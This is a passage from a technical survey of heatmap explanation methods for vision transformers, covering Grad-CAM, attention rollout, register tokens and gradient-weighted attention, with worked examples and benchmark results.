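In *Weakly Supervised Pneumonia Localization from Chest X-Rays Using Deep Neural Network*, Shahi and Bagale (2025) fine-tuned six convolutional networks and a ViT-B/16 to detect pneumonia. All seven models reached 96% to 98% accuracy on the test images. For the ViT's heatmaps, the researchers used the output of the final linear layer in the last block's feed-forward network. Their formula averages the gradients over the patch tokens, excluding the class token.

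If the classifier uses only the class token, all of those gradients are zero and the map is blank. Yet Shahi and Bagale report that the ViT highlighted broad areas of the lungs. Their classifier may pool the patch tokens, which would explain the result, but the paper describes only the layers of the new classification head, not which tokens feed into it. A class-token classifier is more likely, because the experiments ran in PyTorch, and the ViT in torchvision, PyTorch's library of image models, passes only the class token to the head. However, the paper does not name the library that supplied its ViT.

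If the model uses pooling, the gradients are valid, and the map shows the part of the evidence that the last feed-forward network added. If it does not, the published formula cannot have produced the published map. One mistake that would have produced it is averaging over all 197 tokens, in which case the map shows which patches resemble the pneumonia class.

Shahi and Bagale attribute the ViT's broad, less sharply localized map to its global self-attention, but the breadth could equally come from the choice of tensor or weights. They judge the maps of MobileNet-V2, a small convolutional network, the most compact. Their dataset has no outlines of the affected areas, so they could not measure how well the maps matched them.

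*Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (Cedro and Chlebus, 2026) scores five explanation methods, including Grad-CAM, against outlines of diseased areas and animals. For ViT-B/16 and the larger ViT-L/16, Cedro and Chlebus used the second normalization layer of the last block, and they describe using a normalization layer in that block as common practice. But the block has two, and MMPretrain's instructions for ViT name the first, where the patches have gradients. At the second, the patches have gradients only if the classifier pools them, so "a normalization layer in the last block" is not specific enough to establish whether Grad-CAM can produce a map.

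### What a paper needs to state

Wall and colleagues ask researchers to report the following:

- the block and the tensor, named precisely enough to distinguish, for example, the feed-forward output from the block output;
- the output whose gradient they took, and whether they took it before or after the softmax;
- whether the weights come from the patches or the class token, and how the program combined channels, heads and layers;
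- how it handled the class token and any other extra tokens, and how it turned the remaining scores into an image.

The pneumonia example suggests that the map also depends on which tokens the classifier uses, since the same tensor and formula can give a complete map for one classifier and a blank one for another.

A methods section can report all of this in a few lines. For the usual recipe, it could state that the classifier uses the class token, the map comes from the normalized input of block 12, the gradient is taken from the predicted class's score before the softmax, the weights are averages over only the 196 patch tokens, and bilinear interpolation enlarged the 14 by 14 result. Wall and colleagues also accept a citation in place of these details if the cited work specifies them and the researchers mention any departures from it. A link to a code repository alone is not enough.

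They also want the interpretation to match the tensor, so that nobody describes a map of attention weights as if it showed the content of the patches. They do not rank the variants or recommend one, and they did not test any of the maps for faithfulness or stability. They point out that a method described in full mathematical detail may still explain a model poorly.

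## Raw attention maps and attention rollout

Attention heatmaps need no gradients because they display weights that the model computes whenever it processes an image. They also require fewer choices from the user than token Grad-CAM does. But attention is only one part of what a transformer computes, and in many large vision transformers a few background patches receive much of the attention.

### The class token's row

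To draw a raw attention map for ViT-B/16, a program saves the 12 attention matrices of the last block and keeps the class token's row from each. It drops the class token's weight on itself, averages each of the other 196 weights over the 12 heads and arranges the results in the 14 by 14 grid. *Vision Transformers Need Registers* (Darcet, Oquab and colleagues, 2023) credits the popularity of these maps to DINO, a 2021 method for training vision transformers without labels. In models trained with DINO, the last attention layer often outlines objects.

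For models without a class token, such as Swin, *Do All Vision Transformers Need Registers?* (Baxevanakis, Karageorgis et al., 2026) averages all the rows of the attention matrix to show how much attention each patch receives from the others.

A raw map omits most of what happens between the image and the class score. Chefer and colleagues call it "myopic" to reduce an attention head to its weights, since the head also computes values. For example, a patch with a weight of 0.6 and a value vector of length 0.1 adds a vector of length 0.06 to the class token. A patch with a weight of 0.2 and a value vector of length 2 adds one of length 0.4, although it looks three times weaker on the map. *Attention Sinks in VLMs Are Borrowed, Not Seen* (2026) reports similar gaps in some multimodal assistants, where a few image tokens receive 29% to 77% of the attention within the image but contribute only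 3% to 16% of the output vector's length.

The attention weights are also always positive, but the values they multiply can raise or lower a class score, so a patch that counts against "cat" can still appear red in the heatmap. The model computes attention before the classifier, so the map is the same for every class.

Finally, the map covers only the last attention step. Like token Grad-CAM at block 12, it leaves out the information the class token received in the 11 earlier blocks and how much the patch tokens had mixed by then. It also leaves out the feed-forward layers, which can amplify or erase what attention added.

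### Attention rollout

Abnar and Zuidema (2020), in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers*, proposed attention rollout to bring in the earlier layers. It averages the $H$ heads in each layer, mixes the result equally with the identity matrix $I$, and multiplies the matrices of all $L$ layers:

$$\hat A_\ell = \frac12 I + \frac12\cdot\frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H} A_\ell^h, \qquad R = \hat A_L\,\hat A_{L-1}\cdots\hat A_1$$

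The identity matrix represents the residual connection. If a layer adds $Az$ to its input $z$, the output is $(I + A)z$. The rows of $I + A$ sum to two, so rollout halves them so that they sum to one. Entry $R_{ij}$ is the share of token $i$'s final content that rollout traces to token $j$ at the input. The class token's row of $R$ is the heatmap.

Take a model with two layers, one head and three tokens: the class token and two patches, $a$ and $b$. Each triple below lists a token's weights on the class token, $a$ and $b$, in that order. (Softmax weights are never exactly zero, so the zeros are rounded.)

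| Row | Attention weights | After mixing with the identity |
|---|---|---|
| Layer 1, class token | (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) | (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) |
| Layer 1, patch $a$ | (0, 0.4, 0.6) | (0, 0.7, 0.3) |
| Layer 1, patch $b$ | (0, 0.8, 0.2) | (0, 0.4, 0.6) |
| Layer 2, class token | (0.2, 0.2, 0.6) | (0.6, 0.1, 0.3) |

The raw map uses only the last row of attention weights and favours $b$ by 0.6 to 0.2. Rollout considers every path from the class token back to the input. It multiplies the weights along each path and adds up the paths that end at the same patch:

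$$R_{\text{CLS},a} = 0.6\times0.3 + 0.1\times0.7 + 0.3\times0.4 = 0.37$$
$$R_{\text{CLS},b} = 0.6\times0.1 + 0.1\times0.3 + 0.3\times0.6 = 0.27$$

The remaining 0.36 comes from the class token's starting value. Patch $a$ now leads for two reasons. Much of the information added to the class token in layer 1 came from $a$, and the residual connection carried it forward, which accounts for 0.18. Much of the information added from position $b$ in layer 2 had also come from $a$ in layer 1, which accounts for 0.12.

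### Attention flow

Abnar and Zuidema also proposed attention flow, which treats the same weights as the capacities of pipes. A patch's score is the most that can flow between it and the class token. A single path can carry only as much as its narrowest pipe, so in the example $a$ scores 0.3 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.7 and $b$ scores 0.1 + 0.1 + 0.3 = 0.5. The scores need not sum to one, because each is calculated separately with the full capacity of every pipe available.

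Abnar and Zuidema state that, for $d$ layers and $n$ tokens, the computation required is proportional to $dn^2$ for rollout and $d^2n^4$ for flow. For ViT-B/16, which has 12 layers and 197 tokens, these expressions equal about 470,000 and 217 billion. Chefer and colleagues left flow out of their experiments because it was too slow.

Abnar and Zuidema first tested both methods on text. They trained a small six-layer transformer to predict whether the next verb in a sentence should be singular or plural. They then estimated each word's importance in two ways, by blanking out the word and from the gradient at the input. The table gives the rank correlation between the final layer's scores and these estimates, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. The last column is for DistilBERT, a pretrained language model, on a sentiment task.

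| Method | Verb task, blanking out | Verb task, gradients | Sentiment task, gradients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw attention | 0.29 | 0.46 | 0.09 |
| Rollout | 0.71 | 0.54 | 0.13 |
| Flow | 0.70 | 0.61 | 0.14 |

Rollout and flow clearly improved on raw attention in the small model, but in the pretrained model all three were only weakly related to the gradients. Later sections report rollout's scores on image benchmarks alongside those of competing methods.

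### Where rollout's assumptions fail

Rollout assumes that tokens mix linearly, in proportion to their attention weights. This leaves out the value matrices, normalization and feed-forward layers, as well as cancellation between paths. If a patch raises the class score along one path and lowers it by the same amount along another, its net effect is zero, but rollout adds the two paths. Chefer and colleagues give this as one reason rollout often highlights irrelevant tokens. Like raw attention, rollout produces the same map of an image for every class.

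Averaging the heads assumes that they matter equally. Suppose one head puts a weight of 0.9 on a patch and another puts 0.1 on it, but later layers ignore the first head's output and the second determines the prediction. The average is 0.5, five times the weight from the head that determines the prediction. Chefer and colleagues cite earlier work that found that heads in the same layer differ in relevance.

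Attention rollout weights attention and the residual connection equally by convention. The true proportion depends on how long a token's vector is compared with the vector attention adds to it, which varies between tokens and layers. Adding a vector of length 25 changes a vector of length 50 a great deal but hardly changes one of length 500. Vision transformers produce token vectors of both sizes for the same image.

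### Why the rows become alike

Biccari, Huang and Zuazua (2026), in *Interior Interpretability with Attention Rollout*, analysed what happens to the product as layers accumulate. They used the Dobrushin coefficient $\kappa$, a standard measure for matrices whose rows are non-negative and sum to one. It is half the largest total difference between any two rows $p_i$ and $p_k$:

$$\kappa(P) = \frac12\max_{i,k}\sum_j |p_{ij}-p_{kj}|$$

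A value of 1 means that two rows have no overlap, and 0 means that all the rows are identical. In the three-token example, layer 1 has a coefficient of 0.6 after mixing. For a product of matrices, the coefficient is at most the product of the separate coefficients, which gives this bound for rollout, with $A_\ell$ the head-averaged attention matrix:

$$\kappa(R) \le \prod_{\ell=1}^{L}\frac{1+\kappa(A_\ell)}{2}$$

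If every attention matrix in a 12-layer model has a coefficient of 0.5, the bound is $0.75^{12}$, or about 0.03. If each coefficient is 0.9, the bound is 0.54, so depth alone does not guarantee that the rows converge.

The rows did converge in the models that Biccari and colleagues trained to predict a person's age from 72 blood and clinical measurements. The coefficient fell from 0.17 with 3 layers to 0.00076 with 11 and 0.0000015 with 20. These figures are for a rollout matrix averaged over the test set. Averaging tends to make rows more alike, so the rows may differ more in the matrix for a single input. The study did not include image models.

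The class token's row in $R$ is a weighted average of the rows in the product of the lower layers, and the upper layers set the weights. Once convergence makes those rows nearly identical, every choice of weights gives nearly the same result. The late attention steps, which are all that a raw map shows, then have almost no influence on the rollout map, and the class token's map looks like any patch's map.

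Biccari and colleagues stress that identical rows need not be uniform, since every row could put all its weight on the same token. But in their trained models the shared row was fairly close to uniform, and moving about 7% to 8% of its weight would have made it exactly so.

### High-norm tokens in the background

The clean attention maps that made DINO popular were an exception. Darcet and colleagues found bright, isolated spots in the attention maps of three later model families: DINOv2 (DINO's successor), OpenCLIP (an open version of CLIP), and DeiT-III (a classifier trained with labels). Many of the spots were on plain background.

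In the largest DINOv2 model, the patches behind the spots had unusually long output vectors. Most tokens had a norm (length) below 100, but 2.37% exceeded 150. These high-norm tokens formed on patches that closely resembled their neighbours. They emerged around layer 15 of 40, and only after the first third of training.

To find out what the tokens contained, Darcet and colleagues trained linear models on single tokens. These models predicted a token's position in the image correctly 41.7% of the time for normal tokens and 22.8% for high-norm ones. But they identified the type of aircraft in a photograph with 17.1% accuracy from a normal token, 79.1% from a high-norm token and 87.3% from the class token. Darcet and colleagues concluded that the transformer reuses uninformative patches to store information about the whole image. A red spot on empty sky can therefore correctly show which token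 the class token attended to, but still mislead anyone who assumes that the token describes the sky.

Jiang, Dravid and colleagues (2025), in *Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers*, found causal evidence that these tokens lose their local content. They tested CLIP on photographs of objects with misleading words written on them, and it predicted the written label 50.5% of the time. When they made the high-norm tokens form where the words were, this fell to 7.5%, about the same as when they covered the words in the image (7.6%).

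The pattern varies between models. Baxevanakis and colleagues reproduced the main findings on the largest DINOv2 and also found high-norm tokens in small models, such as the smallest DeiT-III they tested. In Swin, the high-norm tokens clustered in coherent regions of the image instead of appearing as isolated spots. In DINOv2-L, the second-largest size they tested, the attention map had bright spots without matching high norms, and they concluded that the two are separate phenomena. The mismatch may arise because they measured norms at the output of the last block. *Vision Transformers Need Separated Local and Global Information Processing* (Ma, Garg and Lucey, 2026) reports that norms in this model drop sharply there. One block earlier, Ma and colleagues measured an average norm of 523 for the background patches with the most attention, compared with 57 for patches on objects.

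Ma and colleagues selected every background patch that received more of the class token's final attention than any patch on an object. Across 100 photographs, these patches received 29% of that attention, while all object patches together received 42%. The selected patches attended heavily to the class token around layers 13 to 15, their norms rose around layer 17, and the class token began to concentrate on them around layers 18 to 20. Blocking all attention from patches to the class token cut their average norm from 523 to 124 and their share of the class token's final attention from 29% to 12%. More of the freed attention went to ordinary background (from 22% to 30%) than to objects (from 42% to 45%), so suppressing the selected patches does not by itself centre the map on the object.

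*Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens in Vision Transformers* (Varma, Rufail and colleagues, 2026) argues that these tokens carry texture and background structure, and disputes that they store global information. The evidence comes from the 2.37% of tokens with the highest norms in one layer of DINOv2-small. Baxevanakis and colleagues found no high-norm artifacts in that model, so these tokens may be the upper end of the normal range of norms.

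### Register tokens

Darcet and colleagues proposed register tokens as another place for the model to store this information. They gave the tokens learned starting values and discarded the registers at the output. A single register removed the visible spots, but they used four in most experiments, which increased computation by less than 2%.

They measured the benefit with LOST, a method that finds objects without labels by comparing a model's patch features. On PASCAL VOC 2007, registers raised the share of images with a correctly located object from 35.3% to 55.4% for DINOv2 and from 11.7% to 27.1% for DeiT-III. For OpenCLIP, the share fell slightly, from 38.8% to 37.1%, but LOST used that model's value vectors, which looked free of artifacts even without registers. This suggests that OpenCLIP's value matrix filters out most of what makes the artifact tokens unusual, and that these tokens'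 attention weights overstate what they pass on.

Adding registers this way requires retraining the model. Jiang and colleagues found a method that doesn't. They traced the high-norm tokens in an OpenCLIP model to the feed-forward layer of one early block, where fewer than ten neurons were consistently very active at those positions. Their method adds one extra token filled with zeros, copies each such neuron's highest activation to it, and sets that neuron to zero everywhere else. The high norm then forms on the extra token instead of on an image patch. Switching the neurons off without moving their activity reduced OpenCLIP's accuracy on ImageNet by about 20%, so the model needs a high-norm token somewhere. Lu, Liao and colleagues (2025), in *Artifacts and Attention Sinks*, likewise found that when they masked the two or three such tokens in an image, other patches took over their role.

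Jiang and colleagues also scored the attention maps themselves against outlined objects in 4,276 ImageNet images. The last column gives LOST's results on the 2007 photographs. All figures are percentages.

| Model | Mean intersection over union | Pixels labelled correctly | Objects located by LOST |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 38.3 | 87.6 | 32.2 |
| DINOv2, trained registers | 33.9 | 91.4 | 56.2 |
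| DINOv2, register added afterwards | 38.9 | 87.6 | 53.8 |
| OpenCLIP | 34.7 | 76.0 | 30.8 |
| OpenCLIP, register added afterwards | 40.0 | 74.2 | 30.9 |

For DINOv2, the added register and the trained registers both greatly improved object discovery. But the attention map's overlap with the object barely changed with the added register and was lower with the trained ones. The model with trained registers comes from a separate training run, which may account for some of the difference. Even so, a map can look much cleaner without outlining the object any better.

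Shi, Yu and Yang (*Vision Transformers Need More Than Registers*, 2026) reached a similar result by comparing vectors instead of attention. The patch most similar to the class token lay inside the box around the object in 42.7% of images for a ViT without registers and 41.5% with them, compared with 68.4% for a convolutional ResNet.

### Whether attention explains a prediction

Before rollout appeared, researchers in language processing had already argued about whether attention counts as explanation. Jain and Wallace started the dispute in 2019 with *Attention is not Explanation*. According to Biccari and colleagues, the critics' two main findings are that attention often correlates weakly with other measures of importance and that very different attention patterns can lead to similar predictions. Wiegreffe and Pinter replied the same year. Abnar and Zuidema cite them for the view that attention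 can offer plausible and meaningful interpretations, even if it is wrong to equate it with explanation.

The register experiments produced an image version of the critics' second finding. Jiang and colleagues could place the high-norm tokens on patches of their choice, even in the shape of a heart, and the class token's attention moved with them. When they moved the tokens out of the image, the attention map changed visibly, but ImageNet accuracy stayed at 71.3% for one OpenCLIP model and 76.4% for a larger one. The location of a bright spot can therefore be unrelated to the prediction. The edit preserved the stored information and changed only where the model kept it, so the result does not show that attention is irrelevant.

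Wiegreffe and Pinter's view has good support when the aim is to find objects, since DINO's attention maps often outline them even though the model is trained without labels. But people using a classifier often want to know why "cat" scored higher than "dog", and neither raw attention nor rollout can show this, because each gives the same map for both classes.

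## Weighting attention by class gradients

Unlike attention weights, the gradient of a class score differs from class to class. Several methods since 2020 combine the two so that the heatmap depends on the class being explained.

### Two heads and two classes

Suppose the last block has two heads, and the class token divides most of its attention between patches $a$ and $b$. The gradient of the class score with respect to an attention weight is positive if increasing that weight would raise the score and negative if it would lower it. For "dog", let the gradient be +1 for every weight in head 1 and −1 for every weight in head 2.

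| | Patch $a$ | Patch $b$ |
|---|---|---|
| Head 1, attention | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Head 2, attention | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Plain average | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Head 1 times the dog gradient | 0.6 | 0.2 |
| Head 2 times the dog gradient | −0.2 | −0.6 |
| Dog map (positive products, averaged over both heads) | 0.3 | 0.1 |

The plain average does not distinguish the patches, but the dog map favours $a$. If the gradients for "cat" are reversed, the cat map favours $b$, with values of 0.1 for $a$ and 0.3 for $b$.

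In a real model, the gradient differs between patches as well as heads. Let $g$ again be the gradient of the score with respect to a head's output $o = \sum_j a_j v_j$. For the class token's attention weight on patch $j$ in the last block,

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial a_j} = g\cdot v_j, \qquad a_j\,\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial a_j} = g\cdot(a_jv_j)$$

The product on the right approximates how much the vector from patch $j$ adds to the class score in that head. It corrects two faults of raw attention, which doesn't reflect the value vector's length or whether that vector raises or lowers the score.

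Each gradient measures the effect of changing one attention weight alone, although the weights in a row must sum to one. In the example, shifting attention from $b$ to $a$ within head 1 would leave the dog score unchanged, because both gradients are +1. The map therefore estimates each patch's contribution, which can differ from the effect of moving attention between patches.

### The 2020 method: relevance times gradient

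In their 2020 method, Chefer and colleagues replaced the attention weight in this product with a relevance score. They pass the class score back through the model by relevance propagation, which assigns a share of it to every entry of every attention matrix. Write $\rho_\ell^h$ for these shares in head $h$ of block $\ell$, and $\nabla A_\ell^h$ for the gradients of the class score with respect to the same entries. Then

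$$\bar A_\ell = I + \frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A_\ell^h\odot\rho_\ell^h\big)^+, \qquad C = \bar A_L\,\bar A_{L-1}\cdots\bar A_1$$

The symbol $\odot$ means multiplying entry by entry, and the plus sign sets negative values to zero. As in rollout, the identity matrix $I$ stands for the residual connection, and multiplying the matrices traces paths through all the blocks. The heatmap is the class token's row of $C$, without the entry for the class token itself.

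Rollout gives attention and the residual connection equal weight in every block, whereas in $\bar A_\ell$ the balance depends on the size of the gradients. If a typical entry outside the identity is 0.01, a path through two attention steps contributes only 0.0001, so the map is close to a plain sum over blocks. Multiplying all the model's class scores by 10 would make the gradients ten times larger and give indirect paths more weight, so the heatmap could change even though the ranking of the classes stayed the same.

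### Tests on ViT-B/16

Chefer and colleagues tested a pretrained ViT-B/16 on ImageNet. They ran the perturbation tests on all 50,000 validation images, masking pixels in order of their scores. For segmentation, they used 4,276 images with outlined objects from 445 categories and counted every pixel above the heatmap's mean as part of the object. The table gives the mean intersection over union and the areas under the accuracy curves for maps of the predicted class, all in percent.

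| Method | Overlap with object (higher is better) | Positive perturbation (lower is better) | Negative perturbation (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP back to the image | 32.89 | 41.94 | 43.49 |
| Grad-CAM on attention heads | 40.82 | 34.06 | 41.52 |
| Raw attention | 46.37 | 23.99 | 45.55 |
| Rollout | 55.42 | 20.05 | 53.10 |
| Partial LRP | 57.94 | 19.64 | 50.49 |
| 2020 method | 61.95 | 17.03 | 54.16 |

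Partial LRP shows the relevance of the last block's attention weights and doesn't use gradients or earlier blocks. The 2020 method performed best on all three measures, although it beat rollout by only about one point in negative perturbation.

The perturbation scores improved to 16.04 and 55.04 when the method's maps explained the correct class instead of the predicted one. The gain is small partly because the two settings give identical maps for every image the model classifies correctly. The scores for the two LRP baselines hardly changed, which fits the researchers' observation that the baselines' maps look about the same for every class.

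Chefer and colleagues also removed parts of the method to see what each contributed:

| Version | Overlap | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | 61.95 | 17.03 | 54.16 |
| Attention weights in place of gradients | 59.88 | 18.23 | 52.88 |
| Last block only | 59.93 | 18.01 | 52.43 |
| One block near the input only | 39.06 | 27.33 | 37.42 |

The last block alone accounts for most of the overlap score, and tracing paths through the other blocks adds about two points. Removing the gradients also lowers the score by only about two points, even though they are what makes the map class-specific. Class specificity has little effect on the score because the benchmark's masks separate foreground from background, not one object from another.

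*GradToken* (Cheng, Liang and colleagues, 2025) used a more demanding test, the PASCAL VOC photographs, which have 20 labelled object classes. With maps drawn for the correct classes, the 2020 method reached an overlap of 44.31, against 24.85 for rollout and 18.40 for raw attention. It led rollout by about 19 points, compared with fewer than 7 on ImageNet.

### The 2021 method: attention times gradient

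Relevance propagation needs a custom implementation of every layer. Chefer, Gur and Wolf (2021), in *Generic Attention-model Explainability for Interpreting Bi-Modal and Encoder-Decoder Transformers*, dropped it and went back to the attention weights themselves:

$$\bar A = \frac1H\sum_{h=1}^{H}\big(\nabla A^h\odot A^h\big)^+$$

This is the calculation in the two-head example. A program needs only to save each attention matrix and its gradient. It then starts with $R = I$, since each token at first contains only its own information, and updates $R$ at every layer, from the first to the last:

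$$R \leftarrow R + \bar A R$$

Suppose that after one layer the class token's row of $R$ has 0.1 for patch $a$ and 0.2 for patch $b$. Patch $a$'s row has 1 for itself and 0.5 for $b$, because $a$ has taken in information from $b$, while patch $b$'s row has only a 1 for itself. In the next layer, the class token has the dog weights from the example, 0.3 on $a$ and 0.1 on $b$. The update gives $a$ a score of 0.1 + 0.3 × 1 = 0.4 and $b$ a score of 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.45. Patch $b$ scores higher, although the second layer gives $a$ more weight, because part of what the class token took from position $a$ had come from $b$.

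For a ViT, repeating the update is the same as multiplying matrices of the form $I + \bar A$, so the two methods differ only in whether they use attention weights or relevance. When Chefer and colleagues repeated the perturbation tests on ViT-B/16, the two methods scored almost the same. For the predicted class, the 2021 method scored 17.32 on positive perturbation, slightly worse than the 2020 method's 17.03, and 54.61 on negative perturbation, slightly better than 54.16. They took this as a sign that relevance propagation is unnecessary here.

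### Attention between image and text

The simpler method also extends to models that process images and text together. In VisualBERT, image and text tokens form one list, so the update above is enough. LXMERT keeps them in two lists and has co-attention layers, in which tokens in one list attend to tokens in the other. The method therefore needs separate tables for relations within each list and between the two lists.

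Let $s$ be the list that receives information and $q$ the list that supplies it. $R^{sq}$ has a row for each token in $s$ and a column for each token in $q$. The tables within a list start as identity matrices, and the tables between lists start at zero. When tokens in $s$ attend to one another, the updates are

$$R^{ss} \leftarrow R^{ss} + \bar A R^{ss}, \qquad R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + \bar A R^{sq}$$

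The second update is necessary because a word may already contain information from the image, which it passes on when another word attends to it. When tokens in $s$ attend to tokens in $q$, the updates are

$$R^{sq} \leftarrow R^{sq} + (\bar R^{ss})^\top \bar A\,\bar R^{qq}, \qquad R^{ss} \leftarrow R^{ss} + \bar A R^{qs}$$

Here $\bar R$ is $R$ with the identity part kept and the rest of each row scaled to sum to one. This gives equal weight to a token's own content and the content it has gathered from its list. Without this step, the gathered content would have little weight, because gradient-weighted values are usually small.

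For example, a text token might attend to image region 1 with a gradient-weighted value of 0.4. If three quarters of the content that region 1 gathered came from region 2 and one quarter from region 3, the rule adds 0.4 for region 1, 0.3 for region 2 and 0.1 for region 3 (ignoring earlier mixing among the text tokens). In LXMERT, the class token is one of the text tokens, so the image heatmap for an answer is the class token's row in the text-to-image table.

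Chefer and colleagues tested LXMERT on 10,000 questions about images, removing image regions in order of their relevance scores. The 2021 method scored 51.10 on positive perturbation and 63.24 on negative perturbation. A version of the 2020 method that used only the last co-attention layer for the image scored 52.75 and 61.46. Putting relevance propagation back into the 2021 method left the positive perturbation result unchanged and lowered the negative one to 62.41. The differences are small partly because LXMERT can often answer from the question alone, so accuracy stays well above zero even with every image region removed.

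The gap was wider for DETR, an object detector whose decoder has one query token for each possible object. Each query's row gives a heatmap for one detection. When these heatmaps were used as segmentation masks on 5,000 photographs from the COCO dataset, their average precision was 13.1, compared with 7.2 for the adapted 2020 method and 0.1 for rollout. The evaluation counted a mask as correct at an overlap of 0.2 or more, instead of the usual 0.5, because the competing methods did barely better than chance under stricter settings.

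### The Grad-CAM baseline

Gradient-weighted attention scored 61.95 against 40.82 for Grad-CAM, but Chefer and colleagues did not test token Grad-CAM. They treated the last block's 12 attention heads as channels because the patch gradients at the final output are zero. They described this as the best way they had found to apply Grad-CAM.

In the two-head example, this version gives the heads weights of +1 and −1 for "dog". The sum is 0.6 − 0.2 = 0.4 for patch $a$ and 0.2 − 0.6 = −0.4 for patch $b$, and the negative value is set to zero. This kind of map contains only attention weights, whereas token Grad-CAM uses the patches' vectors. The low score is therefore for a different method from token Grad-CAM, but Cheng and colleagues copied it into their own comparison as the result for Grad-CAM.

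*LeGrad* provides a closer comparison because its Grad-CAM baseline uses token vectors, although it averages the gradient over the class token as well as the patches. The perturbation scores are for maps of the correct class from OpenCLIP's ViT-B/16.

| Method | Overlap | Pixels labelled correctly | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rollout | 40.64 | 60.63 | 23.03 | 44.36 |
| Raw attention | 43.83 | 65.67 | 20.23 | 46.97 |
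| Grad-CAM on tokens | 44.50 | 70.27 | 22.86 | 45.26 |
| 2021 method | 47.47 | 69.21 | 17.70 | 49.28 |
| LeGrad | 58.66 | 77.52 | 13.97 | 52.27 |

Here Grad-CAM scores only 3 points lower than the 2021 method on overlap and labels slightly more pixels correctly, but it does worse on both perturbation tests. Its perturbation scores are much worse for maps of the predicted class, at 36.52 and 32.01. No other method in the table changes by more than about two points between the two settings, so Grad-CAM may have been unusually sensitive to how the experiment chose the class.

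A third comparison favours the Grad-CAM family. In *Gradient-Skipping Relevance Propagation for Efficient Explainability of Vision Transformers*, Buratti, Marchetti and colleagues (2026) tested Finer-CAM, a variant of Grad-CAM that emphasizes the details separating similar classes. On a supervised ViT-Base, Finer-CAM's highest-scoring pixel fell on the object in 80.5% of images, compared with 76.8% for Chefer and colleagues' 2020 method. Its difference between insertion and deletion areas was also better, at 0.37 compared with 0.29 when the average colour replaced the removed pixels. These comparisons do not rank the methods consistently, and none tests the usual token Grad-CAM recipe against both of Chefer and colleagues' methods on the same supervised model.

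### LeGrad: the gradient without the attention weight

LeGrad uses the gradient itself as the map. At each layer, it averages all the token vectors and applies the classifier to the result to get a provisional class score. It then computes the gradient of that score with respect to the layer's attention matrices, sets negative values to zero, and averages over heads and over the tokens that receive information. The final heatmap is the average of these maps over the layers.

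Leaving out the attention weight can reverse the order of two patches. The 2021 method multiplies the weight by the gradient, so a patch with a weight of 0.5 and a gradient of 0.5 scores 0.25, and one with a weight of 0.01 and a gradient of 2 scores 0.02. LeGrad uses only the gradient, so it scores the second patch four times higher than the first. This lowers the scores of background patches that attract a lot of attention whatever the class, because their gradients tend to be small. But it also means that a patch can score highly when its attention weight is close to zero.

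Another difficulty with the provisional scores is that the model never classifies an image from the average of its layer-6 tokens. Even so, LeGrad did best on every measure in the table, including the perturbation tests, which use only the model's real output. It is also fast because it adds layers instead of multiplying matrices. In the *LeGrad* experiments, it processed 96 images per second, compared with 21 for the 2021 method and 108 for Grad-CAM.

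### GMAR: one weight for each head

*GMAR* (Jo, Jang and Park, 2025) makes a smaller change to rollout, replacing its plain average over heads with a weighted one. Each head's weight is the L1 norm (sum of absolute values) or L2 norm (square root of the sum of squares) of its gradients, divided by the sum of the norms for all heads.

Both versions discard the gradient's sign. In the two-head example, gradients of +1 and −1 have the same size, so each head gets a weight of one half and the map is 0.4 and 0.4 for both "dog" and "cat". The weights can still differ between classes when the gradients differ in size, but a head that lowers a class's score gets as much weight as one that raises it by the same amount.

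Jo and colleagues fine-tuned a ViT-Large on Tiny-ImageNet, a set of 64-pixel images in 200 classes, and enlarged the images to 224 pixels. Average drop is the mean percentage fall in the model's confidence when it receives only the highlighted part of the image. Average increase is the percentage of images for which confidence rises instead.

| Method | Average drop (lower is better) | Average increase (higher is better) | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) |
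|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 22.61 | 65.8 | 10.75 | 10.09 |
| Rollout | 25.78 | 46.2 | 11.97 | 12.17 |
| GMAR, L1 | 23.93 | 56.1 | 12.15 | 10.62 |
| GMAR, L2 | 22.13 | 55.9 | 12.16 | 10.64 |

Both versions of GMAR improved on rollout throughout, but Grad-CAM still scored clearly better on average increase and slightly better on deletion. Jo and colleagues do not state which tensor they used for Grad-CAM, so these results do not show how token Grad-CAM compares either.

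### GradToken: the gradient of the query

GradToken takes the gradient with respect to the class token's query in the last block. For one head, with the symbols used earlier,

$$\frac{\partial y^c}{\partial q_0} = \frac{1}{\sqrt{D_h}}\sum_j a_j\,\big(g\cdot(v_j-o)\big)\,k_j$$

This vector is a weighted sum of keys. A key has a positive weight if its token's value vector raises the class score more than the head's current output does. GradToken scores each patch by the dot product of its key with this vector. As with token Grad-CAM, a patch can therefore score highly because it resembles patches that support the class, even if it received little attention.

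The method fills gaps in the map by averaging the attention matrices of the 11 earlier blocks and using the result to spread scores between patches. It removes negative values within each head before averaging the heads. In tests by Cheng and colleagues on segmented ImageNet images, the overlap was 68.24 with this order, but only 51.32 when they averaged the heads without removing negatives. In one photograph of a dog, six of the 12 heads gave the dog negative values, which cancelled much of the positive evidence from the others. Without the spreading step, the overlap was 58.28.

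Comparing GradToken's 68.24 with the 2020 method's 61.95 overstates the improvement. Cheng and colleagues searched for the best threshold for turning GradToken's heatmaps into masks, but copied the older method's result, which Chefer and colleagues had obtained using each heatmap's mean as the threshold. The two methods are almost equal on mean average precision, which needs no threshold, at 86.10 and 86.03. GradToken has a clearer advantage on the perturbation tests, where it scored 15.97 and 58.37 for the predicted class, compared with 17.03 and 54.16 for the older method.

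### BiCAM: keeping the evidence against a class

The methods above discard negative values or, in GMAR's case, their signs. *What Helps—and What Hurts* (Su and Luo, 2026) introduced BiCAM, which keeps negative values and their signs throughout. In each head, BiCAM multiplies the class token's attention to a patch by the dot product of the patch's value vector and the gradient at the head's output. It then sums these products over all heads in the last eight of the 12 blocks.

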